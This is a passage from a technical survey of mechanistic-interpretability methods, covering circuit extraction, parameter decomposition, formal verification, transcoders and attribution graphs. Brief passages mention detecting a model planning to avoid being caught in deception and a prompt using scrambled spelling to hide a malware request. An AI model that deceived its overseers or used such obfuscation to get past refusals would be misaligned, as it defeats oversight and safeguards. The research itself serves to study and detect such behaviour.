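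The researchers can then change the value of a channel in a sparse circuit, translate the change, and add it to the dense model's activations. In one test, they used a channel that records the type of quotation mark. They gave the dense model a string that began with a double quote and added the translated change for a single quote. The probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. In a second test, they changed a channel that signals whether a line of code should end in a colon, as `while True` should. The dense model became more likely to add a colon after `return True`, where it doesn't belong, but the effect was weaker.

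This shows that the sparse model's channels correspond to directions that affect the dense model, but not that the dense model computes those values with the same circuit. The bridges translate the stream between layers and don't show how each layer produced it. The team presents the results as preliminary and suggests that it might be feasible to train a bridged model only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as text involving deception.

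### Rewriting a dense matrix

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start with the dense model's own weights. They approximate a weight matrix *W* as a product of two matrices that are mostly or partly zeros:

*W* ≈ *AB*

The numbers that pass from *A* to *B* serve as new components. Each reads from a few of the original inputs, through the non-zero entries in one column of *A*, and writes to a few of the outputs, through a row of *B*. The method looks for the factors that minimise

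E‖*hW* − *hAB*‖²

where *h* is an activation that the matrix receives on real text, while limiting the number of non-zero entries. The program improves *A* with *B* fixed, then *B* with *A* fixed, and repeats. Researchers can then score, keep or ablate the new components like any others.

A few thousand tokens were enough to approximate one MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small closely, while methods that train replacements needed about a million. The resulting circuits also had fewer edges than those from trained replacements at the same level of sufficiency or necessity. Yan and colleagues tested whether any factorisation would do this by trying two exact ones with dense factors, and both needed more edges. This is partly because of how edges are counted. The matrix has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so each component in a dense factorisation usually adds 3,840 edges. They also report needing fewer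 components, which is a fairer comparison. The advantage in edges held for one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model.

Replacing one matrix leaves the rest of the network intact, so it is weak evidence about whether a whole circuit can be isolated. In a harder test, the team replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. The small errors accumulated, and the loss reached 3.90. Retraining the non-zero entries on 20.6 million tokens of text lowered it to 3.44, while a sparse model trained from scratch on 2.9 billion tokens reached 3.45. On two tasks, the circuits from the two models were similar in quality. On the indirect-object and docstring tasks, however, removing the circuits from the rewritten model hurt performance as expected, while removing them from the model trained from scratch did almost no damage or even helped.

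This is a large reduction, but the comparison is with a mildly sparse model. About 68 per cent of the weights in both models were zero, compared with about 99 per cent in the OpenAI model that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied. The scores also measure each circuit against the retrained network, so a circuit with a perfect score could still misdescribe GPT-2 Small wherever the two networks differ. Yan and colleagues also caution that the new components interact with one another and may not each have a single meaning.

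### Splitting the weights into simple parts

Parameter decomposition also rewrites the weights but requires the parts to add up to the original. It looks for parts that each do something simple, with the network needing only a few of them on any one input. The earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, made each part as large as the whole network and used gradients to estimate which parts an input used. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, call this version impractical because it takes too much computation and is sensitive to its settings.

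Their replacement divides each weight matrix into very simple pieces:

*W* ≈ Σ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ

Each piece measures how far an activation points in the direction *v*ᵢ and writes that amount in the direction *u*ᵢ. There can be more pieces than channels, which lets the method handle superposition. In the example with two channels and three concepts, each concept could have its own piece to read its direction. When the input contains a bracket, the piece for quotation marks gets −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the network doesn't need that piece for that input. Training is designed to find pieces like this by ablating random combinations of the pieces that the current input shouldn't need and penalising any change in the output.

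Local loss landscape decomposition, a related 2025 method, uses gradients instead of ablation. It looks for a set of directions in weight space such that, for any one input, a few of them account for how changing the weights would alter the output.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire replaced the random ablations with adversarial ones. They decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, whereas earlier work had decomposed only toy networks and a single layer of GPT-2 Small. Many pieces had recognisable roles, and several spanned multiple attention heads. For example, two pieces, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, accounted for the model's general ability to look at the previous token. The team also changed how the model predicts words for emotions by hand-editing the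 relevant pieces.

In the forum post announcing this work, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team reports that the adversary seemed important for identifying which pieces the output depended on. They conclude that most published methods for finding subnetworks are open to some doubt because they use random replacements or look for the most nodes they can remove. Drori's results support this view. However, other researchers have had mixed results with the adversarial method. When Yan and colleagues applied it to one matrix of GPT-2 Small, the output never came close enough to the original model's for a fair comparison of circuits, so they had to use a modified version. They were testing a rival to their own method, but their result suggests that the decomposition is still difficult to train.

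Another difficulty is that the method separates parts by finding inputs that need one and not another. A commenter on the announcement worried that the computations most worth understanding, such as a model's planning to avoid being caught in a deception, might be active on a large share of tokens. According to the reply, the method still found the two pieces for attending to the previous token, which are active on nearly every token, but several circuits in one layer would be hard to separate if all were active all the time, and circuits always active on exactly the same inputs could not be separated even in theory.

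## Can an isolated circuit be verified on every input?

Suppose that a network receives a number *x* between 0 and 1 and computes

*y* = *x* + 10 ReLU(*x* − 0.9)

A researcher proposes a circuit that keeps only the first term, and tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. The circuit matches the network exactly at all ten inputs, but at *x* = 1 the network outputs 2 and the circuit outputs 1. More tests would make the researcher more likely to notice the mismatch, but any finite number of tests leaves gaps between the tested inputs.

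A proof can cover inputs that were not tested. When *x* is at most 0.9, the ReLU outputs 0 and the circuit is exactly right. When *x* is larger, the error is 10*x* − 9, which rises in a straight line to a maximum of 1 at the end of the range. These two short calculations cover infinitely many inputs. If the researcher can accept an error of up to 0.5, the circuit is accurate enough for every *x* up to 0.95 and for none above it.

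### Guarantees for small image classifiers

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* applies the same idea to image networks. Its first guarantee concerns inputs. A circuit *C* of the network *G* is input-robust if

|*f*_C(*z*) − *f*_G(*z*)| ≤ *δ* for every *z* in *Z*

where *Z* contains a few real images and every image that differs from one of them by at most *ε* in each pixel. In the experiments, *f* is the logit of the right class, and everything outside the circuit is set to zero.

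The second guarantee keeps the image fixed and varies the stand-ins for the removed parts. The circuit's output must stay within *δ* of the network's for every set of stand-in values that the full network produces together on some image in *Z*.

Existing verifiers check one network at a time, so the researchers join the full network and a copy of the circuit into a single network with a shared input. They then use the verifier to check whether any image in *Z* makes the two logits differ by more than *δ*. To check the second guarantee, they give the circuit in the joined network the original image and the full network any image in *Z*. They also add connections that copy the full network's values into the removed parts of the circuit.

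The verifier, α-β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower bounds on each neuron's output and uses them to bound the difference between the logits. If that bound is below *δ*, the proof is complete. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases, such as a particular ReLU being on or off, and recalculates the bounds for each one. The number of cases can double with every ReLU, so the researchers stopped most queries after 45 seconds and recorded the result as unknown.

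The search resembles ACDC, but it accepts a removal only if the verifier proves that the guarantee still holds. The researchers compared this with a search that only measured the error on three sample images. The table shows the results for the input guarantee.

| Network | Components | Size with sampling | Sampled circuits that pass | Size with proof | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
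| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

Sampling took less than a second. All the circuits found with proofs pass, because the search rejects any that don't. Their size is more informative, since they are only slightly larger than the sampled circuits, most of which fail. However, sampling was a weak baseline because it never tested an altered image. The failure rate also depends on the measure. When the digit circuits only had to preserve half of the right class's lead over the runner-up, 73 per cent of the sampled ones passed.

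The circuits grow quickly as the region widens. On the digits, raising *ε* from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average circuit size from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons. A circuit that provably matches the network over a wide region may therefore be nearly the whole network.

The results for the second guarantee are harder to interpret. Excluding cases where the verifier ran out of time (31 per cent of circuits for CIFAR-10), between 33 and 63 per cent of the circuits found with zeros or means passed. But the values substituted for the removed parts came from near-copies of the same image, so they kept almost all the information those parts normally supply. In another experiment, which required both guarantees, the search accepted an empty circuit in one case, which the researchers excluded. Showing that a circuit is sufficient would require *Z* to include images different enough to remove the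 information, such as other digits.

### How small is the smallest circuit?

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* also separates four meanings of "minimal". Its example has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and six components. The first carries *x*₂, the second and third each carry *x*₁, the fourth and fifth each carry *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, and the sixth is always 0. The network combines all six with XOR. Identical values cancel, so the output is *x*₂.

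| Guarantee | Requirement for a working circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | 1, 2, 3 |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it works | 2, 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit anywhere works | 1 |

A search that removes one component at a time until it can't remove another without changing the output guarantees only local minimality. Starting from all six components, it would remove the sixth and then stop, because removing any one of the other five changes the output, even though removing components 2 and 3 together does not.

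One pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. The researchers prove that added components never break it when the circuit must satisfy both guarantees together, the stand-ins come from a region that includes all the test inputs, and the network can reach every mixture of values from different inputs. The last condition is demanding, and the network with two paths that both carry *x* fails it because one path can never carry 0 while the other carries 1.

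Under the same conditions, the researchers can also put a lower limit on the size of any working circuit. They look for blocking sets, which are groups of components that break the network when removed together. Every working circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, so it can't be smaller than the smallest group of components that does. On the digit network, they checked blocking sets of up to three neurons, which took thousands of queries per image. Some of the circuits they had found matched this limit, so no smaller circuit exists, though there may be others of the same size. For example, in the two-path network with zero ablation, the only blocking set is the pair of paths, and either path alone is a smallest circuit.

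### What does worst-case hardness mean?

These searches are slow partly because the problems are computationally hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) formalised the questions that researchers ask about circuits in multilayer perceptrons and worked out how hard each is to answer.

| Question | For one input | For every input |
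|---|---|---|
| Do some *k* or fewer neurons reproduce the output alone? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can ablating *k* or fewer neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can copying *k* or fewer neurons' values from another run bring over that run's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some *k* or fewer neurons overlap with every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the loss of any *k* neurons from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
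| What is one quasi-minimal sufficient circuit? | Tractable | Open |
| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs and not to another? | Tractable | Open |

A problem is "tractable" if an algorithm can solve it in time that grows as a fixed power of the network's size. Nobody knows such an algorithm for any NP-hard or coNP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Problems that are complete for Σ₂ᵖ are probably harder still. Running a proposed circuit is enough to check it on one input, so the difficulty in that case comes from the number of candidate circuits. Checking even one candidate on every input requires searching through the inputs.

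Many of the hard problems stay hard even for shallow networks or when approximate answers are acceptable. One exception is the question about losing neurons from a given group, which becomes manageable for a single input if the group is small.

Quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find because the search can halve the problem at each step. With 31 neurons in a fixed order, the program first removes about half. If the output stays the same, it removes more, and otherwise it restores some. After about five tests, it has a working circuit and one neuron whose removal breaks it, though many of the others may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC, which also runs in polynomial time, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to solve the harder problem of finding minimal ones.

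If NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, as is widely believed, then no fast algorithm can find the smallest sufficient circuit in every possible network. But an algorithm could still work well on trained networks. Programs for satisfiability, the best-known NP-complete problem, often do well in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate some questions about single inputs into satisfiability problems. They accept that trained networks might have structure that makes these problems easier, but think the evidence so far is against it.

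They also suggest that simplified models can match the original on familiar data but fail elsewhere, as Friedman and colleagues found, partly because a circuit that works on every input is harder to find than one that works on a single input. This seems to overstate the role of difficulty. A simplification can fail on new inputs just because nobody tested it on them, and that would happen even if good circuits were easy to find.

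### Can a solver match a circuit to a program?

On a small enough set of inputs, researchers can try to prove that a circuit does the same thing as a short program. *Symbolic Circuit Distillation* (2026), an informal project announced on the forum Hacker News, attempts this for the circuits that close strings and track bracket depth in OpenAI's sparse models. It trains a tiny ReLU network to match a circuit exactly on a limited set of inputs, typically sequences of 5 to 10 tokens from a small alphabet. It then assembles candidate Python programs from ready-made parts such as counters and toggles. Finally, an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical and arithmetic conditions, looks for an input on which a candidate and the ReLU network disagree, and returns either such an input or a proof that none exists.

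The readable program is useful, but the proof adds less than it might seem to. To know that the ReLU network matches the circuit, someone has to compare them on every input in the set, and they could compare the Python program with the circuit in the same way. With four kinds of token and sequences of length 10, there are only about a million inputs.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, makes the same point about a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and 128 possible inputs for each of two tasks. Trying every input was enough to show that its circuits matched their programs. A solver was more useful for claims about continuous changes, such as how far the final residual stream can move without changing the answer. If every number in the stream can change by up to *ε*, the right token *y* still beats a competitor *t* as long as

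*m* > *ε* Σᵢ |*u*ᵧᵢ − *u*ₜᵢ|

where *m* is the logit difference and *u*ᵧ and *u*ₜ are the weights that turn the stream into the two logits. If the weights differ by 2, −1 and 1, the sum is 4. A logit difference of 0.06 is then safe against any change below 0.015.

For a model the size of GPT-2 Small, Somani had to change the network before verifying a circuit. The modified model has no layer normalisation, and its attention and MLPs use simpler functions that a solver can handle. In the circuit, a short program replaces the attention calculation and uses the tokens to choose positions. Somani then adjusted only the weights that carry information through this program, because in the small model ordinary retraining had restored the behaviour by bypassing the program. The final circuit for closing quotation marks has three edges, and Somani verified it on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds.

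The bracket task uses the same algorithm with different symbols, but its extracted circuits were repeatedly close to right but not exact on inputs outside the data used to extract them. A score on sampled inputs could easily have missed these errors. The only exact circuit kept all 144 attention heads.

### Shorter proofs from better explanations

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of a model to prove claims about its performance. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. Running a model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

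The attention head attends more strongly to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, while the order of the numbers hardly matters. Consider the input 12, 47, 50, 20. The last number affects the calculation because the head attends from it, and 12 and 47 draw some attention away from 50. The proof checks sequences that contain only 50, 20 and one other value, assumes the worst order, and uses the results to cover mixtures such as 12 and 47. This takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking every combination, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent.

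Proofs that use more of the explanation are even shorter, at around 2²¹ operations, but the best of them guarantee only about 70 per cent accuracy. Part of the loss occurs because the proof has to assume the most damaging values for anything the explanation leaves out, which Gross and colleagues call "pessimal ablation". If ten unexplained terms can each shift a logit by 0.5, the proof has to allow for a shift of 5, even if the terms nearly cancel on real inputs. In a deeper network, such errors can build up until the guarantee is useless.

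Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs required more understanding of the model, and some evidence suggested that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity. So far, researchers can apply this test only to very simple networks. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), compact proofs and provable circuit discovery still work only on small models.

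### Does the proof cover the full network?

A compact proof gives a bound on the accuracy of the full model, and the verifier for image circuits compares each circuit with the full network directly. A proof that a program matches a circuit covers only part of the distance. If *P* is the program, *C* the circuit and *G* the full network, then on any input

|*P*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)| ≤ |*P*(*x*) − *C*(*x*)| + |*C*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)|

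*Symbolic Circuit Distillation* aims to prove that the first term on the right is zero on its chosen inputs. The second term needs a separate proof over the same inputs and with the same stand-ins. For the OpenAI circuits, the available evidence is a low average loss on sampled prompts, after mean ablation and an adjustment to the logits. A Python function could therefore match the string-closing circuit on every short sequence while the full model got some of them wrong. Somani acknowledges a similar gap, saying that the verified circuit belongs to the altered model, not the original.

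Machine-checkable certificates could at least show which links have been proved. *BlockCert* (2025) proposes attaching them to the mechanisms extracted from each transformer block. Some software similarly comes with a proof that it obeys a safety policy, which the user can check without trusting whoever wrote the code.

Proving both links still wouldn't show how the network produces its output. In the two-path network, a researcher could prove both links for path *a* under zero ablation and never discover path *b*.

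## When is it better to run a substitute model than a piece of the original?

The components kept in an isolated run can still be very hard to understand, as they were in the Code Llama circuits. Researchers can instead train a more readable component to do the same job as the original, then trace the computation through it. Replacing a component with a trained imitation is also better than ablating it, because the imitation's output depends on the input it receives from the rest of the network.

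The bridges between sparse and dense models are one use of this idea. Most other work keeps the original attention heads and replaces the MLPs with imitations.

### Imitating an MLP

A transcoder is a separately trained network that receives an MLP's input and predicts its output. It has many more units than the MLP, but only a few of them are active at a time. Researchers call these units features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), define a transcoder as

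*z* = ReLU(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc)

TC(*x*) = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

where *x* is the MLP's input and *z* is the list of feature activations. Training minimises

‖MLP(*x*) − TC(*x*)‖² + *λ* Σ *z*ᵢ

The first term of the loss penalises poor imitation, and the second penalises active features. A sparse autoencoder can show what the network represents at one point, but not how an MLP turns one representation into the next.

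Transcoders also make connections between features simple to calculate. If an earlier feature with activation *z* writes to the residual stream in the direction *d*, and a later feature reads in the direction *r*, the earlier feature directly contributes *z*(*d* · *r*) to the later one. For example, if *d* · *r* is 0.5, an activation of 3 contributes 1.5. Only *z* changes with the input, so *d* · *r* describes the connection on every input.

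Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 features from a transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, so describing the computation did not make the features harder to read.

### Replacing every MLP at once

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to whole models at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The imitation of the MLP in layer ℓ is therefore a sum over layers:

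*ŷ*(ℓ) = *W*(1→ℓ)*a*(1) + *W*(2→ℓ)*a*(2) + … + *W*(ℓ→ℓ)*a*(ℓ)

where *a*(1) lists the feature activations in layer 1, and *W*(1→ℓ) determines what those features write to layer ℓ. Training again rewards accurate imitation with few active features.

A cross-layer transcoder shortens the explanation when several layers repeat the same concept. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven features, all of them for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in layer 1.

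The researchers then built a replacement model, which keeps the original attention heads but replaces every MLP with the transcoder. For an 18-layer research model, their largest transcoder had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on an average token. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's about half the time. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. This excluded easy cases, so the match would probably be higher on ordinary text.

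A match of 50 per cent is impressive for a model with all its MLPs replaced, but far too low for the substitute to replace the original. The match is low partly because errors build up. The transcoder learned from the original model's activations, but in the replacement model it receives activations already altered by its earlier errors.

### An exact copy for one prompt

To match the original more closely, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the numbers it uses to rescale the residual stream, and freeze both in the substitute. At every layer and token position, they also add a constant that corrects the transcoder's error.

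Suppose one number in an MLP's output is 5 on one prompt and the transcoder predicts 4.2. The researchers add an error term of 0.8, which makes the local model exactly right. If that number is 2 on another prompt and the transcoder predicts 2.9, the same error term raises the prediction to 3.7 and makes it worse. The second prompt needs an error term of −0.9 and its own attention patterns.

The exact match is therefore no evidence that the transcoder is good. A transcoder with no active features would also match exactly, with an error term of 5. A transcoder's usefulness depends on how much of the computation passes through features rather than error terms, which nobody can interpret. In one example, a prompt used scrambled spelling to try to hide a request for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the source of the model's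 refusal.

The local model also freezes attention, so it does not explain why a head attended to a particular token. For example, after "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the original model predicts "Sally", and the local model traces this to the earlier "Sally". For induction, the reason a head attended to that earlier token is the part most worth explaining. The older circuit methods, which treat a head's queries and keys as separate nodes, could show it.

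### From a graph to a test

With attention and rescaling frozen, only the features are non-linear. The researchers can then draw an attribution graph whose nodes are active features, input tokens, error terms and output logits. Each edge is the source's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. If a feature's incoming edges are 1.5, 0.8 and −0.3, they add up to 2.0, and the feature is active if this sum exceeds its threshold.

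Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program prunes the graph. It takes the absolute value of every edge and scales the edges entering each node so that they add up to 1. If *A* is the resulting table of edges, the influence of every node on every other is

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *A* covers paths of one step, *A*² paths of two steps, and so on. The program keeps the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then removes weak edges between them. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. People then group similar features by hand, and they still find the graphs slow to understand.

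For the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph shows one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the answer. The researchers tested this in the original model by reversing the sign of the features for a number ending in 6. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the approximate size but added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same pattern, reversing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment is good evidence that the paths are separate, but weaker evidence for the exact arithmetic in each.

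This test is more demanding for some parts of a graph than for others. If a graph shows feature A exciting B and B exciting C, changing A is almost guaranteed to change B, because the connection is linear and the experiment also freezes attention. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether C and the output respond. The researchers also usually changed groups of features together and chose the range of layers where the change had the greatest effect, which made the test easier to pass.

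Broader tests gave mixed results. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. In another test, Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes to the original and the local model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The mismatch grew considerably over later layers, so long chains in a graph need more checking than single steps.

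### Connections that do nothing useful

A graph covers one prompt, but the transcoder's weights are the same for all prompts, so reading the circuit directly from those weights would be much more useful. This is difficult because many features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions.

Suppose feature A writes in the direction (1, 0) and feature C in the direction (0.8, 0.6). Feature B reads in C's direction because it depends on C. The connection from C to B has strength 1, but the connection from A to B has strength 0.8, even if A is irrelevant to what B computes. If A and B are never active together, that connection has no effect. In the 18-layer model, a significant share of even the largest positive connections joined features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens.

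In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, using a transcoder for its MLP. They wrote out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and logits, which came to about 331 million.

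In one example, the model has to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection can only make predictions worse, though other paths normally outweigh it. It goes straight from a token to a logit without passing through the transcoder, so the transcoder's poor imitation of the original can't be the cause. The interference is already in the original network, and rewriting the network as separate connections makes it look like part of a circuit.

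Turner and colleagues estimated each connection's effectiveness, which is how much the model's predictions change without it, and measured its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when they remove it. A connection's size predicted neither measure well. Removing the least effective 70 per cent of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01.

Even after filtering, there are far too many connections to read. Nearly half of those in a random sample were helpful on average, which suggests that a model with a single layer has tens of millions worth keeping. Turner and colleagues think that choosing better features would help more than improving the filter. For now, graphs of single prompts are easier to read partly because they leave out every feature that is inactive on that prompt.

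### The same answer by a shorter route

Interference makes a correct description hard to read. A substitute can also be easy to read and wrong, because it may compute the right output by a different method. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list:

*y*ᵢ = ReLU(*x*ᵢ) + ReLU(−*x*ᵢ)

A transcoder normally learned the same method as the original network. But when Olah made one list, three 1s followed by zeros, appear repeatedly in the training data, the transcoder learned a single feature that recognises the whole list and outputs the answer. A faithful imitation needs three active features for this list, which the original network treats like any other.

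In this small example, Olah could remove the memorised feature by also training the transcoder to match how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input. He describes the note as very preliminary. He also points out that a single-layer transcoder has limited room to diverge from the original, because it has to match it after every layer.

A cross-layer transcoder has more room. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at ICML 2026, shows that one can rewrite a deep computation as a sum of shallow ones. The example is a network with four inputs, each 1 or −1, that checks whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. The first layer computes

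*e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1), *f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1)

*g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1), *h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1)

and the second layer computes

*i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1)

When *a* and *c* are 1 and *b* and *d* are −1, *e* and *g* are both 1, so *i* is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If either pair matches, *i* is 0.

A first-layer feature can get the same result in one step by computing ReLU(*a* − *b* + *c* − *d* − 3). This is 1 on the input just described and 0 on the other 15. The feature can write to *e*, *g* and *i* all at once, so only one feature is active where a faithful imitation needs three. Similar features can handle the other three inputs for which *i* should be 1. This shortcut agrees with the original on all 16 inputs but not under other tests:

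| Test | *i* in the original | *i* with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1, *b* = −1, *c* = 1, *d* = −1 | 1 | 1 |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 1, *c* = 1, *d* = −1 | 0 | 0 |
| The first input, with *e*, *f*, *g* and *h* set to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *a* = 1.5, *b* = −1.5, *c* = 0, *d* = 0 | 1 | 0 |

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on the 16 inputs, and it learned a shortcut of this kind. It reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without activating any feature in the second layer. Someone reading its circuit would wrongly conclude that the network computes *i* directly from the inputs. Separate transcoders for each layer also reproduced the outputs perfectly, but they computed *i* from *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*, as the network does.

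The usual training penalty encourages the shortcut because an active feature can write to extra layers with little added penalty. In Anthropic's version, the penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's output vectors. If one feature writes to four layers with strength 1 in each, that length is √4 = 2, while four separate features that each write to one layer would have a total length of 4.

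The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers throughout. The two kinds also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, predicts the word "sell" in the MIT software licence. The separate transcoders had general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and weakening these features made the model predict "selling" instead. The cross-layer transcoder had no such features, and its graph looked like simple memorisation. Nobody knows the true circuit, so the explanation from the separate transcoders could be wrong, although the change to "selling" is evidence for it.

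The researchers proposed several remedies but had not tested them systematically. They considered the most promising to be penalising a feature's output to each layer separately, so that a feature writing to four layers incurs the same penalty as four features. Another is to let features write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training. Both would sacrifice some of the short explanations that motivated the design.

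### Are ordinary neurons good enough?

Some of these risks come from training any substitute, so it matters how much the substitute improves on the original neurons. For subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues found circuits of neurons, which need no extra training, that were about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features at the same level of faithfulness. This suggests that a substitute may not make circuits much sparser.

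Arora and colleagues also repeated one of Anthropic's case studies, in which the model goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for the separate steps, such as mapping the city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the model's answer. Circuits made of ordinary neurons can therefore be small and also show intermediate steps.

Ameisen and colleagues had judged neurons less favourably. In their tests, both kinds of transcoder did much better than neurons on automated measures of how understandable each unit was. The two findings are compatible because Arora and colleagues counted how many units a behaviour needs, and a circuit of 200 neurons can be small even if many of them also respond to unrelated things. Arora and colleagues compared neurons mainly with sparse autoencoders, so their results don't show that neurons match cross-layer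 transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues set weakly active neurons to zero before comparing them, which may have put neurons at a disadvantage.

### Choosing between them

A substitute is most useful when a researcher has one puzzling output and no idea which concepts produced it. Its features come with examples of text that activates them, and its attribution graph suggests how they affect one another. An isolated circuit is better for a behaviour the researcher can already define with a dataset and a metric. It is also safer when the behaviour depends on where the model attends, since attribution graphs omit this.

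The two approaches also require work at different times. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one H100 GPU takes about 210 hours for 2 million features and a 2-billion-parameter model, and about 3,800 hours for 5 million features and a 9-billion-parameter model. After that, each new prompt takes little compute. Extracting a circuit doesn't require this training, but each new behaviour needs its own data and search. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that generates attribution graphs for popular models with public weights, which makes the method easier to try. A researcher with a single question and a limited budget should probably start with neurons.

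The larger difference is in the evidence needed to apply a conclusion to the original. An isolated circuit uses the original's weights, so we still need to check whether it behaves the same way inside the full network and whether it leaves out another route. A substitute needs both checks and a third, because its features may interact in ways that the original's components do not. Matching the original's output can't rule this out, as the shortcut for *i* shows.

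The researcher has to choose the layers beforehand, make the predicted changes in the original network, and look for effects at least two steps away. If the graph connects an early layer directly to the output, they should also block what that layer passes to the layers in between. In the example, a single run with *e*, *f*, *g* and *h* set to 0 is enough to rule out the shortcut.
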